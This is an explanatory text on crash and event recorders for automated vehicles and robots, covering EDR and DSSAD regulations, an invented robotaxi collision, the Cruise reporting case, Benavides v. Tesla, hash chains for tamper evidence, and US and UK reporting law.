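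For the taxi, the natural first candidates for proof are the monitor, the fallback controller and the software that writes the crash record. Each is ordinary code, and engineers can describe what it must do in a few pages. A certifier could let proof-checking software check the proof and spend her time reviewing those pages, for instance to see whether the braking rule assumes a dry road.

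## What an autonomous vehicle or robot records

The taxi's crash record may lack the facts that an investigator needs, even if a certifier has proof that the software writing it is correct. Somebody has to decide in advance what the recorder will save and when.

Airliners carry two recorders that run for the whole flight, so no particular event has to trigger them. The flight data recorder logs measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and the other records voices in the cockpit. Both overwrite their oldest data, and the flight data recorder holds at least 25 hours. Its memory sits in an armoured case that can withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

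Car recorders are much cheaper and save much less. Most keep only a few seconds, and only if something triggers them.

### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the module that controls a car's airbags. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), an American rule on how much these recorders must save, describes how one works. The module continually updates its temporary memory with the latest few seconds of data. When a crash exceeds a set threshold, the module copies the data to permanent memory. A capacitor powers the copying because the crash may have cut off the battery.

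The UN's requirements are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). Under this version of the regulation, any one of these events triggers a recording:

- The car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h, lengthwise or sideways, within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset goes off.
- A device outside the cabin that protects pedestrians and cyclists goes off, such as a bonnet that pops up to cushion the impact.

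The EDR saves speed, accelerator position, braking and steering twice a second for the five seconds before the crash. It also records whether systems such as automatic emergency braking were active. During the impact it records the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second, along with when each airbag fired. The memory must have room for at least three events. When it is full, a new event normally replaces the oldest one, but the recorder locks any event in which an airbag or a pedestrian protection device went off. The data must survive a loss of power and the official crash tests.

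An EDR saves no sound or video. Regulation 160 also leaves out the location, the date and the time, so the record identifies a crash only by how many times the car had been switched on. The order of events can also be uncertain, because a reading labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the impact.

The EU has required event data recorders (EDRs) in all new cars since July 2024. American law does not require them, but sets standards for those that manufacturers choose to fit. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had an EDR that met these standards. A 2024 American rule extends the recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must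 comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year.

### Why hitting a pedestrian may leave no record

A pedestrian is too light to slow a car by much. If a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a person of mass m and carries them along, its speed falls by

Δv = v × m / (M + m)

A 2,000 kg taxi that hits a 75 kg adult at 30 km/h loses about 1 km/h. To lose 8 km/h from the impact alone, it would have to be travelling at about 220 km/h. Hard braking removes roughly another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so the total is about 5 km/h, still below the 8 km/h threshold. A cyclist is only slightly heavier, so the taxi that turned across the cycle lane would also stay below the threshold.

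The other triggers may also miss a collision with a pedestrian. Airbags protect people inside the car and do not normally inflate when it hits a pedestrian. A pop-up bonnet triggers a recording under Regulation 160, but the regulation does not require cars to have one, and these bonnets typically work only above about 25 km/h. The American rule has no such trigger. A member of the public told NHTSA that the 8 km/h threshold could miss collisions with pedestrians, and the insurers' institute IIHS suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA replied that the subject was outside the scope of its rule, since Congress had ordered the agency to settle only how long an EDR should record.

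When an automated car does trigger its EDR, some entries can mislead. Regulation 160 defines braking by whether somebody pressed the pedal, and accelerator position by what the driver requested. A taxi that brakes hard by itself could therefore leave a record with the brake "off". GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a plan to revise the definitions for vehicles that either a driver or an automated system can operate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on recorders chose in February 2026 to analyse the overlap between EDRs and another device, the DSSAD, before deciding what EDRs in automated vehicles should record.

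### What a DSSAD adds

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records who or what was driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, introduced it for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver looks away. Each entry contains a flag, a reason, a date and a time to within a second. The software version in use must also be identifiable.

On a motorway trip, the DSSAD makes its first entry when the driver activates the automated driving system. If roadworks lie ahead, the system prompts the driver to take over, and the DSSAD logs the request and whether the reason was planned or unexpected. If the driver takes the wheel, the DSSAD logs the deactivation. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, and the DSSAD logs that too. It also records serious faults, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, each with its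 own flag.

These flags can establish who was responsible. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, gives the example of a DSSAD record confirming that the automated system was in control during an incident. In Great Britain, the company authorised to answer for the self-driving system would then be legally liable instead of the person on board. But the flags do not show why the car hit someone. Regulation 157 requires only the flags, and the EDR records the details of a crash.

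Regulation 185 requires much more. Its recorder provisions grew out of guidance that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, endorsed in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). The drafters later moved the guidance into an annex to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises a later version, under which the DSSAD logs activation, deactivation, departures from the operational design domain and fallback responses. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also saves a time series of the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

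The time-series data include images from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A draft did not specify whether these images were mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on recorders agreed in April 2026 to make them so, and a correction in May added the word "Mandatory" to the text prepared for the June vote.

The rules on storage are less demanding than those for aircraft. Under Regulation 157, new entries replace the oldest ones when the memory is full, and an investigator must be able to read the data after an official crash test, even if the car's main power supply has failed. For Regulation 185, the working group agreed wording on power and communication failures in February 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs lists fire-resistant storage as unresolved. This gap matters for electric cars, whose batteries can burn for hours. The guidance on Regulation 185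 allows storage on or off the vehicle, and a copy stored elsewhere would survive a fire if the car had sent it in time. The guidance also calls for an interface that follows a published standard, so that investigators can retrieve the data without a tool that only the maker has.

China already has a compulsory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, which has applied to new types of automated vehicle since January 2026. Like Regulation 185, it combines a log of events with more detailed data about collisions. The United States has no equivalent requirement. An IEEE vehicle technology group urged NHTSA to adopt the DSSAD standard IEEE 1616.1, but the 2026 rule changed only the timetable for EDRs.

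### A low-speed collision, second by second

In an invented accident, a driverless taxi passes a parked van at 18 km/h and a woman steps out from behind the van. The taxi has a current EDR and a DSSAD that follows Regulation 185. Nobody in the taxi can take over, so there is no takeover request. The example assumes that the DSSAD detects the contact, its detailed data all cover the same 14 seconds as the images, and it lists an object only once the driving software has accepted that object as real. The last column shows what data would be available if the developer kept everything.

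| Time from contact | What happens | EDR | DSSAD | Full developer log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 minutes | The taxi sets off | Nothing | Activation flag, with date and time | Everything from here on |
| −7 s | It approaches the van at 18 km/h | Nothing | Images and speed begin | Raw data from every camera and laser scanner |
| −2 s | The woman's head appears over the van's bonnet. The network scores it 0.3 for "pedestrian", and the software needs 0.5 | Nothing | An image that includes her head, but no listed object | The image, the score and the threshold |
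| −1.2 s | She steps out and the score passes 0.5 | Nothing | A pedestrian about 5 m ahead | Her predicted path |
| −0.6 s | The taxi starts to brake | Nothing | Falling speed | The other manoeuvres that the software considered |
| 0 s | It hits her at 7 km/h | Nothing | Collision flag | Sensor readings of the contact |
| +0.4 s | It stops | Nothing | Zero speed | The command to remain stopped |
| +7 s | A bystander reaches her | Nothing | Last image | Images continue |
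| +12 s | The taxi pulls over to the kerb | Nothing | Possibly a flag, but no image | Images, and any messages to and from remote staff |

The EDR saves nothing because the taxi's speed never changes by more than about 3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. An investigator with only the EDR would have no evidence from the taxi that a collision happened.

With the DSSAD, she can establish that software was driving, that the woman was visible at least 0.8 seconds before the software listed her, and that the brakes came on 0.6 seconds after that. She can also calculate that the delay in detection mattered, because at −2 seconds the taxi was about 9 metres away and, with the same 0.6-second delay before braking, would have needed only 5.5 metres to stop.

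The DSSAD doesn't show why the software took 0.8 seconds to list the woman. The network might have given her head no score, or a later stage might have discarded a confident detection as a reflection. The developer's log shows which happened, and each fault would need a different repair.

If the taxi had not detected the contact, or if the DSSAD's detailed recording had depended on the EDR's threshold, the DSSAD would hold only the activation flag and other routine entries. Automated vehicles therefore need a trigger that responds to contact with a person as well as to a sharp change in speed.

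The last row of the table shows that the images stop after seven seconds, although a car's behaviour after a collision can injure someone lying beside or under it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's list of open questions about Regulation 185 in September 2026 included recording after an automated car has brought itself to a safe stop. The UK's paper also sets out three options for recording after some systems leave their operational design domain.

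### Two readings a second or ten

An EDR recording at 2 Hz can miss a driver who taps the brake and releases it within half a second. If the invented accident had triggered the taxi's EDR, the recorder would probably have saved only one reading at that rate between the start of braking and the impact. At 10 Hz it would have saved about six, enough to show how hard the taxi braked.

The case for a longer recording comes mainly from a study that NHTSA commissioned from Virginia Tech. The researchers examined five-second EDR records from real crashes and found that the start of the driver's steering was missing in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of those in which a car left the road. They then used recordings of everyday driving to estimate how long drivers' actions before a crash last, and concluded that 20 seconds would capture 90% of them. Excluding intersections,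 12.3 seconds would be enough.

Manufacturers and engineers disputed the conclusion. General Motors told NHTSA that, in its experience with police and accident reconstructionists, eight seconds was more than enough. The engineering body SAE objected that the study measured what drivers did, not what caused the crashes. It added that some older recorders registered steering only beyond 16 degrees, so smaller corrections looked like no steering. NHTSA accepted that smaller steering movements could matter but kept the 20-second recording period, arguing that investigators need to know what happened before a crash to determine its cause.

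A British government presentation to the UN group gives another reason for longer records. It describes a collision, investigated by America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in which a car gave its driver a series of alerts. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the first lasted five seconds, the second lasted eight, and a third told the driver to put their hands on the wheel. Neither a five-second record nor the seven seconds of images under Regulation 185 would cover the whole sequence, although the DSSAD's flags would give the time of any takeover request.

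NHTSA and General Motors estimated the extra data differently, and both estimates can be right because they cover different sets of measurements. NHTSA counted 11 readings for each measurement under the old rule and 201 under the new one. For the seven measurements that the rule covers, the extra data for two events come to 2,660 bytes, about as much as a page of text. General Motors said that each event would grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, because it records 46 measurements and prefers to sample them all at the same rate, which the rule does not require.

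The Alliance for Automotive Innovation estimated that longer recording would cost an average of $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. NHTSA estimated that a larger capacitor would cost two cents more than the old one. The capacitor is only a small part of the change, because the EDR shares a module with the airbags and engineers have to check that longer recording does not interfere with them. Other objections were weaker. SAE said that capturing 20 seconds of data would require a crash-test building more than 985 feet long. NHTSA replied that the car could idle before it accelerated.

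Manufacturers and suppliers supported the delay until 2031. In its 2026 rule, NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million by avoiding redesigns in the middle of a model's production. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed it, arguing that the changes were small and that full compliance would come more than ten years after the deadline Congress set.

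At the UN, the working group chose a sampling rate of 10 Hz over 2 Hz in March 2026 for its next revision of Regulation 160, despite industry opposition. Regulators wanted the extra detail for reconstructing accidents. In June, governments and industry still disagreed over sampling rates, and the disputed text remained in square brackets, which UN drafters use for text that is not yet agreed. The revision is due in March 2027.

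### What counts as a detected object

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) can save both the camera images and the list of objects the software detected. If a cyclist appears in the images but not on the list, the error was probably in perception. If the cyclist is on the list, the investigator can examine how the software predicted the cyclist's movement and planned the vehicle's.

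This comparison depends on what counts as "detected". A car's sensors produce many faint or brief signals, most of which turn out to be nothing. If the record lists only the objects the software accepted, it leaves out the real objects the software wrongly dismissed, such as the woman's head with its score of 0.3, which an investigator would most like to find. Listing every signal would take more memory and make the important ones harder to find.

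GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) records a proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on detected objects and data precision. The group approved definitions of detected objects the same month. Even a good definition suits some designs better than others, because an end-to-end system, which uses a single learned model, need not produce a list of objects. Its developer could train it to output one for the recorder, but the car might not use that list to drive.

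### Near-miss triggers

A recorder triggered only by a collision also misses close calls. If the woman had stepped back in time, the taxi would still have detected her late, but the DSSAD would have kept no images. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When the taxi's software recognised the woman as a pedestrian, she was 5 metres away and the gap was closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision was one second. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would have started a recording whether or not the taxi hit her.

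Choosing a threshold that catches dangerous moments without flagging ordinary traffic is difficult. In the Commission's October 2026 test of warning indicators, time to collision rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 83.2% of the time.

Triggering a recording correctly is harder, because almost all driving is normal. Suppose a taxi checks its surroundings once a second for ten hours a day and wrongly detects danger in 1% of those checks. It would make 360 needless recordings a day, which could overwrite the recording of a real near miss. The score is not enough to work out how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. It also concerns crashes, so it doesn't show how well the same measure identifies near misses.

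Manufacturers and suppliers have made a similar complaint about lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They argue that triggers such as sudden deceleration are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive for a recorder that stores detailed data over several months. They would rely instead on a detected collision, together with either the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

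Locking important recordings and deleting obvious false alarms would reduce the problem, and memory is cheap enough to store far more than three events. A more basic weakness is that the car can calculate time to collision only for objects it has detected. If the taxi never detects a cyclist, a near miss triggers no recording. The taxi would not brake hard for the cyclist either, so a braking trigger would also miss the event, although continuous video might show the cyclist swerving.

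In March 2026 the UN group concluded that it needed to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety. It left the matter to a second phase of work on the DSSAD, so the first version of Regulation 185 will probably take effect without a near-miss trigger.

### The ethical black box

Robots other than vehicles are generally not required to carry a recorder. In 2017 Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they saw such records as essential to holding anyone accountable for an accident, though the box does not assess whether the robot behaved ethically.

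A draft open standard followed in 2022. It covers social robots, such as companions, toys and care robots, and allows the recorder to be either a separate device or a piece of software. One part of the record identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it. The rest consists of time-stamped entries, whose fields depend on what the robot has:

- what the software told each motor to do, and what the motor did
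- battery level and readings from touch, distance and motion sensors
- camera images, sounds and speech
- the state of the network connection
- a code for each decision, with room for the reason

Recording both the software's commands and the machine's movements lets an investigator distinguish a bad command from a mechanical failure. If a care robot rolls into someone's leg, for example, the log could show whether the software commanded it to move forward or a wheel failed to stop.

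The ethical black box records continuously, as a flight recorder does. This suits social robots because they can cause harm without an impact. A toy that tells a child to keep it warm under the bedclothes, for example, would not set off a crash sensor. But continuous recording in a home also creates a detailed account of private life, and a box that records from cameras and microphones is far more intrusive than an EDR.

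Developers have built versions of the box for small research robots, including the e-puck, a wheeled university teaching robot. Researchers have also used the box in staged accidents. Its clearest influence is on IEEE 7001, which specifies much the same records in its levels for accident investigators. There is little sign that companies have put it in commercial products, and no regulator appears to require it. A manufacturer that adds one pays for the hardware, creates evidence that could be used against it in court, and gains little unless its competitors must do the same.

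### What mandatory recorders leave out

Several groups told NHTSA that a longer event data recorder (EDR) recording would not be enough for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. The NTSB said that understanding crashes involving driver assistance takes more pre-crash data than the current rules require. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted records of gradual sensor deterioration, how the car detected objects and how it processed its response. NHTSA may consider additional data in a later rule.

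The DSSAD fills part of this gap, but the record would still lack a learned component's internal states, such as the numbers each layer of a neural network passes to the next when it processes an image. Those numbers could help an investigator find the layer at which a faint image of a cyclist was lost. Neither the EDR rules nor the DSSAD guidance includes them in the data to be recorded.

The main obstacle to saving a neural network's intermediate values is their volume. Suppose a taxi has eight cameras that each take 30 images a second, and its network produces 10 million intermediate values per image. At two bytes each, that is 4.8 gigabytes a second, or about 67 gigabytes for the 14 seconds around one collision. An investigator may be able to recreate the values instead by running the original sensor data through the same version of the software, but this requires the complete inputs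 and a copy of the exact network. Compressed images from a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) may differ from the ones the network received, and the developer may have replaced the network several times since the accident.

These omissions are more serious in end-to-end systems. Japan's October 2026 paper on such systems lists three concerns: limited visibility into how they reach decisions, difficulty reproducing their behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. In a conventional driving system, the list of detected objects helps an investigator separate perception faults from planning faults. With an end-to-end system, she may have only the input images and the steering and braking output.

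## Who holds the records and how they can be trusted

In the invented collision beside the parked van, an investigator can learn why the taxi was slow to recognise the woman only from the developer's log. The developer stores that log, decides who sees it and wrote the software that decodes it. The investigator therefore has to get the log from a company that its contents may embarrass, and needs some reason to believe that it is complete and unaltered.

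### From the car to the courtroom

The record is first stored in the taxi's memory. The taxi bundles the relevant files and sends them over the mobile network to the developer's servers. The developer's staff use the files to write a report for the regulator, and may later have to give them to investigators or the woman's lawyers.

| Stage | Who controls the record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
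| Car's memory | Whoever has the car, such as its owner, the police or a repair shop | New data overwrite the record, or nobody except the maker can decode it |
| Upload | The maker's software | The connection fails, or the car deletes its own copy once the server confirms receipt |
| Maker's servers | The maker | Staff delete the files, mislabel them or search in the wrong place |
| Report to the regulator | The maker's legal and safety staff | They leave out facts, file late or mark parts as confidential |
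| Court case or investigation | Lawyers, experts and investigators | One side delays or supplies an unusable format, or an expert misreads the data |

Most of these failures can happen without any dishonesty, and they do less harm if more than one copy of the record exists. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points to one such copy on a small memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard. Its data can go back to the day of purchase, but it is in a proprietary format and "super painful" to extract. Koopman advises anyone who has a serious crash to make sure that nobody touches the computer.

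### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

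More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, and they had a 45-second video that showed it. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, employees described the accident to NHTSA by videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play the video, but technical difficulties kept NHTSA from seeing the part that showed the dragging.

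That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash as well as before it. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the report then or in a follow-up ten days after the accident. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report. NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, but the first written report would have misled any official who relied on it.

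Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagree about what the DMV saw. In the DMV's account, summarised in notes by Luu, Cruise showed a video that ended before the dragging and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at every briefing, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted playback at three.

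Cruise published and accepted the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm found that Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and wait for questions, and blamed this on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead. Cruise called these "third-party findings", but Smith points out that both Cruise and GM were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and that the report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. Because Quinn Emanuel worked for the company it was reviewing, it was not a third party in the sense that a certifier is.

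In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, although the charge concerned the written report and the law firm's conclusion was largely about the briefings.

The penalties came from four authorities:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
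- California's utilities regulator ordered Cruise to show why it should not face penalties. Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024, and the regulator later approved a payment of $112,500.
- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). CarPro adds that the company had to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules.
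- Federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, under which they could revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in San Francisco. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

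### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise's staff had the record of its crash and failed to describe it. In Benavides v. Tesla, Tesla said for years that it did not have the record of the crash in that case.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

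Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and asked for a package of data called a collision snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer compiles its data into one file after a crash, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can use the file to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems detected and planned in the moments before impact.

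McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. After that, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, Corporal David Riso, tried twice to get the data, without success. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) quotes his testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and advised him what to put in a letter instead. Tesla's reply included call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a drive and told him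 the data was corrupted.

The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Whether he switched it on matters because a computer may install updates or write new files when it starts, and these can overwrite what remains of a deleted file.

In 2023 the plaintiffs formally requested the crash data. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla said it had searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. It told the court in May 2024 that it had no further car log data.

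The plaintiffs recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol that August. A self-described hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected, and the two sides agreed on terms for extracting the data directly from the unit.

Forensic examiners copy the memory chip bit for bit, including the space that the computer treats as empty. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that points to it, so its contents remain until other data overwrites them. In October 2024 greentheonly opened such a copy and within minutes found the crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also found the snapshot's file name and its location on Tesla's server, Electrek reports.

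Tesla then admitted that it had held the file from the beginning. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against Tesla without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She found negligence but was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information", and she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data.

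Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla had no motive to hide the file, because the data showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the same data showed that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy. Electrek treats the episode as a deliberate cover-up, but the judge did not go that far after reviewing the depositions.

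On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, of which $200 million was punitive according to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the missing data was improper and prejudicial. Fortune (2025) reports that the company again called its failure to offer the data earlier a mistake. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

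Tesla has appealed. Business and legal groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs in July supporting the company, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

A different judge reached a harsher conclusion in a separate Florida case, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders to hand over documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test material four days before the hearing. A record can therefore be missing because of carelessness or defiance, and outsiders may need years of litigation to learn which.

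### Hash chains

Cryptography can make it much harder to alter a record without anyone noticing. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single digit of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new record and on the hash before it:

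hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. We can show how the chain behaves with a toy version of H that multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value h₀ is 100, and the three records are the taxi's speeds in km/h.

| Record | Speed | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
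| 1, before braking | 18 | 718 | 718 |
| 2, at impact | 7 | 213 | 209 |
| 3, after stopping | 0 | 621 | 553 |

Suppose an employee changes the impact speed from 7 to 3 to make the collision look milder. If he leaves the hashes alone, the second record no longer matches its stored hash, 213. If he recalculates them, the chain is consistent but ends in 553, so an investigator who knows that it should end in 621 can tell that somebody changed the records. With the toy function, the employee could easily get back to 621 by also changing the final speed from 0 to 68. With SHA-256, he would have no feasible way to find a change that restores the original final hash.

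The taxi can also sign each hash with a secret key stored in a secure chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so a repair shop could not rewrite the chain and pass it off as the taxi's own. But a maker that controls the key can write a new chain and sign it.

To guard against tampering by the maker, someone else must hold a copy of the latest hash. The taxi could send it to a regulator, an insurer or a commercial time-stamping service once a minute. At 32 bytes each, that is about 46 kilobytes a day. The hash does not reveal the camera images or anything else in the log, so the outsider can store it without creating a privacy problem. Surety, a time-stamping company, began printing hashes in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* in 1995, which made them almost impossible to withdraw.

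The outside copy also shows whether records have been deleted from the end of the log. If the maker deleted the third record, the other two would still form a valid chain ending in 213, and only someone who had received 621 would know that a record was missing. The outside copy does not protect records written after it was sent, so the taxi should send an extra hash as soon as it detects a collision, before a damaged battery or aerial cuts it off.

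If an outside party had held a hash of the snapshot in Benavides, it would have shown in 2019 that the file existed. Tesla would then have had little basis for concluding from an empty search that the car had produced nothing. But the hash could not have restored the file if every copy had been lost.

### Events that were never logged

A hash chain protects whatever the software records, including its mistakes. If a faulty sensor gives the taxi's speed as 7 km/h when it is really 12, the chain preserves the wrong figure. In the Cruise collision, the software classified the impact as a side collision, and a log with valid hashes would have contained the same error.

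The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If a taxi brushes a cyclist without detecting the contact, the log contains no collision entry and the hashes still match. Engineers can expose some gaps by having the recorder write a numbered entry every second, even when nothing happens. An investigator could then see that the recorder had stopped for a minute, but not that it had run normally and missed the cyclist. She would need a source outside the car to discover the contact, such as a street camera or the cyclist's own account.

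Cruise's misleading report would also have passed every such test, because the video was genuine and the omission was in the text that employees wrote about it. Only someone who compared the report with the video could have caught the omission.

### Reporting duties in the United States

NHTSA learns of most crashes involving automated vehicles through its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system or advanced driver-assistance system is in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. Cruise filed its incomplete reports under this order.

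NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. Minor crashes of automated vehicles must be reported only if they cause at least $1,000 of property damage. A crash involving driver assistance no longer needs a report merely because a vehicle was towed. The longer deadline gives companies more time to establish the facts, but it would not have corrected Cruise's report, because its staff already knew about the dragging when they filed it.

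The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, because federal law limits the paperwork that agencies can demand. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection for three years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). By May, it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026), which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A lapse matters because companies can generally escape penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks current approval. NHTSA had received 14 comments on the March notice and accepted more until 25 June.

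NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Tesla routinely withheld its narratives through 2025, while Waymo published its own. NHTSA's staff can read withheld narratives, but outside researchers cannot. Without narratives, researchers could not repeat the work of the insurers' institute, which read hundreds of Waymo crash accounts to decide which ones counted.

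### Who owns the data in a recorder

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an American car's EDR belong to the car's owner or, if it is leased, to the lessee. Anyone else needs the owner's consent or a court's authorisation to read them. There are exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic research, but investigators and researchers must not disclose who was involved. Federal rules also require manufacturers to make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available.

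This protects a private driver's data from insurers, but it does much less for the victim of a robotaxi crash. The taxi's owner is usually the company that operates it, so the law gives the data to the party with the most to lose from releasing them, and the woman beside the parked van would have to go to court to get them.

The Act's definition of an EDR also excludes sound and video. It does not cover a snapshot stored on a manufacturer's server, which was the decisive record in Benavides. To get such files, plaintiffs depend on the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence in a lawsuit, which work badly when a company wrongly believes it has no relevant files.

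Federal investigators are in a stronger position because NHTSA and the NTSB can both demand records, though the NTSB often relies on the manufacturer to decode them. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, told Fortune (2018) that Congress might have to protect the agency's access to data from computer-driven cars, as it had for aircraft recorders. Fortune found no evidence that Tesla had withheld anything from the NTSB up to then. The NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes, so most victims cannot rely on its powers.

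### Inspectors and offences in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can require the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to hand over information. The company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information, when it applies for authorisation or answers an official demand. A senior individual whom the company has nominated can also commit an offence. The maximum penalties include prison, and they are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured in an event connected with the false or missing information.

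An omission like Cruise's could therefore get a named manager prosecuted as well as the company fined. This should make managers read reports more carefully before they sign them, but it might also lead lawyers to vet every sentence, which would slow reporting.

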